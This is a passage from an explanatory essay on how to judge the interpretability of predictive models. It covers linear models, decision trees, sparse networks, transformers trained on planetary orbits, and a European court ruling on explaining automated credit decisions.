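1a3orn accepts that researchers can make networks somewhat more interpretable, and claims only that there is probably no *substantially* easier alternative for general intelligence. Sparse networks support this claim because they require at least 100 times as much computing power, which is acceptable for a small experiment but would be impractical for the largest language models.

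One response is that people who want to understand a complicated system should restrict how they build it. Programmers can often prove that software is secure if they wrote it in a suitable language with that proof in mind, but proving the same thing about an arbitrary program from the internet is extremely difficult. Similarly, one might hope to train networks to store what they learn in a consistent format. Such a network could still be enormous, but so is a dictionary, and people use one easily because every entry has the same layout.

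Nobody has yet trained a highly capable model that works like this. Gao and colleagues suggest that capable language models may share some simple circuits with small sparse ones. If so, studying the small models would show researchers what to look for in the capable ones. They also say that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

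## How to judge the interpretability of a predictive model

A parameter count leaves out how a model's parts are arranged and what its reader already knows, so comparing models requires a better measure. Ghiringhelli (2021), in *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences*, asks for a rigorous metric of transparency so that scientists could compare models' readability as routinely as their accuracy. He expects a law to be simple enough that "our brains can process most if not all of its consequences". General relativity would have failed that test for decades, and Ghiringhelli calls it more complex than classical gravitation.

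Räz studied models that nearly everyone considers interpretable and concluded that a single metric of interpretability may be unattainable even for these much easier models.

### Formulas and trees

Räz asks whether people can understand the function that a trained model computes, meaning what it predicts across the whole range of inputs. He starts with linear models:

$$f(X) = \beta + w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \dots + w_nX_n$$

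Here the $X$s are inputs, and training determines $\beta$ and the weights $w$. People understand a linear model through the form of this formula. Each input's contribution doesn't depend on the others, and the same change in an input always has the same effect, so the model's behaviour at one point shows how it behaves everywhere. For example, if an extra £1,000 of income lowers one loan applicant's predicted risk by 0.3 percentage points, it does so for every applicant.

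A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts one value for each:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, I(x \in R_i)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the case $x$ falls in region $R_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the prediction for that region. Suppose a lender uses the following tree to predict the chance that an applicant will not repay a loan:

| Income | Next question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
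| Above £30,000 | Missed a payment in the past year? | 12% | 3% |
| £30,000 or less | Savings above £5,000? | 6% | 20% |

People understand a tree through this partition of the inputs. A reader can't infer anything about the other regions from one of them, so they have to take in the whole partition before looking at the values. For example, an applicant with an income of £29,000, savings of £6,000 and one missed payment has a predicted risk of 6%. A pay rise to £31,000 doubles her risk to 12%, because the prediction now depends on her missed payment instead of her savings.

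Räz looked for a mathematical property that could explain why linear models and decision trees are both interpretable, and did not find one. Linear functions are smooth and never change direction, while the predictions of even a small tree can jump, and can rise and then fall. The only functions in both families are constants, which predict the same value for everybody. Trees also need a limit on their size, since one that keeps splitting can fit any finite data set perfectly.

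More general models keep some features of each. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve but still adds up the contributions:

$$f(X) = \alpha + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_n(X_n)$$

A reader can plot each curve separately. The curve for age might fall until 50 and then rise, and it would be the same for rich and poor applicants.

Another method, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), builds its function from bent lines that are zero on one side of a chosen value and sloped on the other. It can also multiply these lines. The product of a bent line in income and one in savings might be zero except for applicants with high incomes and low savings, a little like a region of a tree. Grouping the terms by how many inputs they contain shows which inputs act alone and which act together.

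MARS first builds a model that is too large, then removes terms using a score that balances accuracy against simplicity. Even within this one method, simplicity has two parts, because the score adds a penalty for using many variables to a penalty for making many splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh the two penalties against each other.

### Four dimensions and no single score

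Räz identifies four dimensions along which interpretability varies. Each suggests a question to ask of a model:

- **The number of inputs.** How many facts about a case does a reader have to keep track of?
- **The size of the model.** How many terms or splits does it have, and could its designers remove some without making the predictions much worse?
- **Non-linearity in one variable.** If only one input changes, does the output follow a straight line, a bent line or an arbitrary curve?
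- **Interactions.** How many other inputs does a reader need to know before saying what a change in one of them will do?

A parameter count mostly measures a model's size. General relativity is very small by that measure, but its equations are non-linear and the components of the metric all affect one another. Räz does not discuss general relativity, which is not the kind of trained function he has in mind, but his dimensions suggest why a theory with two constants can be so difficult. Deep neural networks usually do badly on all four dimensions.

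The dimensions trade off against one another, which is a reason not to combine them into one score. A small tree can be easy to read even when three or more inputs interact, since each interaction is only a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A rule that called every model with such interactions uninterpretable, because nobody can draw the result as a surface, would wrongly exclude that tree. Additive models allow complicated curves but forbid interactions, while MARS allows some interactions but restricts the curves. Which is easier to understand depends on the data and the reader.

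Räz compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a particular proof works. Similarly, people can establish exactly what they understand about a particular model without a scale that covers every model, so Räz doesn't conclude that interpretability is ill-defined.

### Structure and scientific content

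Räz leaves out how a model relates to the world. Gambhir and colleagues cover part of this under a separate term, explainability. They define interpretability as how far people can work out, at least roughly, what happens inside a model and how that produces its output. Explainability is the ability to connect that interpretation with existing knowledge in the relevant science, which is close to what Rowan and Doostan call interpretability.

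Cosmologists use short formulas for how the density of dark matter changes with distance from the centre of a clump. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they fitted the parameters to simulations and can't explain why the curve has that shape. The formulas are therefore interpretable without being fully explainable. Gambhir and colleagues think the reverse doesn't generally happen, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to anything else.

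They treat ease of description in two ways that do not fit together well. They list things that people need in addition to a mechanistic account of a model's calculations: access to the model, its code and parameters, documentation, and the ability to retrain it. They put ease of description under documentation, and call these axes "orthogonal to mechanistic interpretability". But they also compare interpretability as a whole to description length. If ease of description is only one part of interpretability, a short description can't guarantee the other parts.

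Their most practical advice is to decide in advance what to do with an interpretation. Suppose a computer search through gravitational data, carried out before anyone knew about general relativity, had produced this formula for the potential energy of a planet:

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

The first term is Newton's. A physicist could blame the second term on a poor measure of simplicity, trust the program less, or suspect that Newton's theory was incomplete. That suspicion would have been right, because general relativity adds a term of this form for an orbiting planet, with $\alpha$ depending on the planet's angular momentum. But a physicist who chose between these responses only after seeing the formula could easily have picked the one that suited their existing beliefs. Gambhir and colleagues add that if no interpretation would change what anyone did next, people should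 ask whether they needed an interpretation.

### Good predictions without the short law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planets to test whether a model that predicts well enough must have found the law behind the data. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, even for solar systems outside its training data.

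They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

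$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all, and neither do two of the others. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

These formulas describe the network's behavior after extra training on a new task, not the rules it used to predict orbits. Symbolic regression also returns its best formula even when there is no law to find, so the strange cosines may only mean that the predicted forces followed no simple rule. In either case, the network predicted orbits extremely well without learning a usable law of gravity.

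In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training with an unrelated random code for each bin. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

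With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal values almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two past positions, the results were the other way round. Two are enough for Newton's mechanics because, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position $\vec r_{t+1}$ follows from the last two:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

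Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the effect of the Sun's gravity, so a network that learns this rule well has to more or less calculate the force.

The networks that used more past positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore have picked one whose method was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's.

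Their method also has limits. People have to know which quantity to look for, and, as Gambhir and colleagues warn, a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A new task that depends on the same law, like the force predictions, is a useful further check. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's law would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

### Results that nobody can understand

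Some scientists doubt that people should insist on understanding a model. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, uses the example of top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from their decay products. Physicists traditionally look for signs they understand, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks that are trained on simulated data and not given this knowledge identify top quarks significantly better.

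Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but Schwartz writes that the network always does better than those quantities alone, and he expects the gap to grow. He thinks the network's power lies in this extra performance, so an explanation in terms of the simple quantities leaves out the most important part.

Schwartz adds that people value symmetry and good notation because these make physics easier for humans. Machines may use more powerful concepts that no human can ever grasp. Krenn and colleagues argued that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz replies that we understand calculus, yet nobody expects us to teach it to a cat.

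His case for a widening gap relies heavily on size. He compares the roughly 100 trillion synapses of a human brain with the 540 billion weights of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, and estimates that such models were growing tenfold each year. This argument also counts parameters, but researchers have explained a network with 227,000 weights better than one with 432. The top quark example is better evidence, but it shows only that physicists have not explained the extra performance, not that they never could.

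Gambhir and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think that models which people can neither interpret nor explain have "a questionable role in science", and conjecture that people must be able to explain or partly interpret something about any model with predictive value. They don't prove this, and a partial explanation would fit much of what Schwartz says.

Schwartz's attitude may do little harm in identifying top quarks, because physicists can test the network on simulated collisions in which they know which particles were present. But a lender never finds out that it refused a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. The person it refused may be the only one with a reason to look for the error.

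That person needs an explanation they can use. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement.

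A customer could therefore have everything needed to repeat the calculation and still lack an adequate explanation. Räz makes the related point that people cannot challenge predictions without knowing what they are. The applicant with the pay rise could use the lender's tree to see that the missed payment counted against her, check whether the lender's record of it was correct, and object that earning more should not double her risk. This is an advantage of the small models that Rudin recommends for decisions about people.

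### Four models compared

The table applies five tests to general relativity, Kepler's third law, the lender's tree and ARC's 432-weight network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers. An asterisk marks a judgement rather than a count or an established result.

| | General relativity | Kepler's third law | Lender's tree | ARC's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 2 | 1 | 6 | 432 |
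| Description length | One line for a physicist who knows tensors; perhaps a few thousand bits as a program* | One line for anyone who knows school algebra | About 60 bits for a reader who has a list of possible inputs* | About 14,000 bits at 32 bits per weight |
| Calculation by hand | Possible for a physics student with one spherical mass; hopeless for anyone with merging black holes* | Easy for anyone with a calculator* | Takes anyone a few seconds* | Takes a patient person about a day* |
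| Foreseeing the direction of change | Specialists often can, but were wrong about some cases for decades* | Anyone can: a larger orbit takes longer | Anyone can who has the whole tree in view* | Anyone can say how the right answer changes, but nobody can reliably say when the network will get it wrong* |
| Derivation from known principles | Physicists can derive it if they accept Carroll's four assumptions | Students of Newton's mechanics can derive it | Nobody can, because it summarises data* | Nobody has, though ARC explained part of it |

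The tree's six parameters are its two thresholds, £30,000 and £5,000, and its four predictions. Choosing each of the three questions from a list of 16 takes 4 bits, each threshold takes 8, and each predicted percentage takes 7, for a total of 56 bits. A few more bits for the shape of the tree bring the estimate to 60.

The network's description length depends on how precisely its weights are written down. If 8 bits per weight were enough, the network would need about 3,500 bits, roughly the same as informal estimates for general relativity. By this measure the two would be about equally simple, even though physicists can derive general relativity from a few assumptions and nobody can fully explain the network.

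Kepler's law shows what a derivation adds. In symbols, the law is $T^2 = ka^3$, where $T$ is the period, $a$ the semi-major axis and $k$ the free parameter. For a circular orbit around a much heavier body of mass $M$, gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle:

$$\frac{GM}{a^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 a}{T^2} \quad\text{so}\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3$$

The unexplained constant $k$ depends on the mass of the central body. A student who knows this can predict that $k$ will be larger for the moons of Jupiter than for the planets, because Jupiter is lighter than the Sun. Kepler's law alone gives no reason to expect this.

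Kepler's law does well on every row partly because it predicts only how long an orbit takes. It predicts nothing about light, clocks or black holes, so its good results don't make it a substitute for general relativity. But an expert in general relativity would probably use Kepler's law too if the only question were how long Mars takes to go round the Sun.
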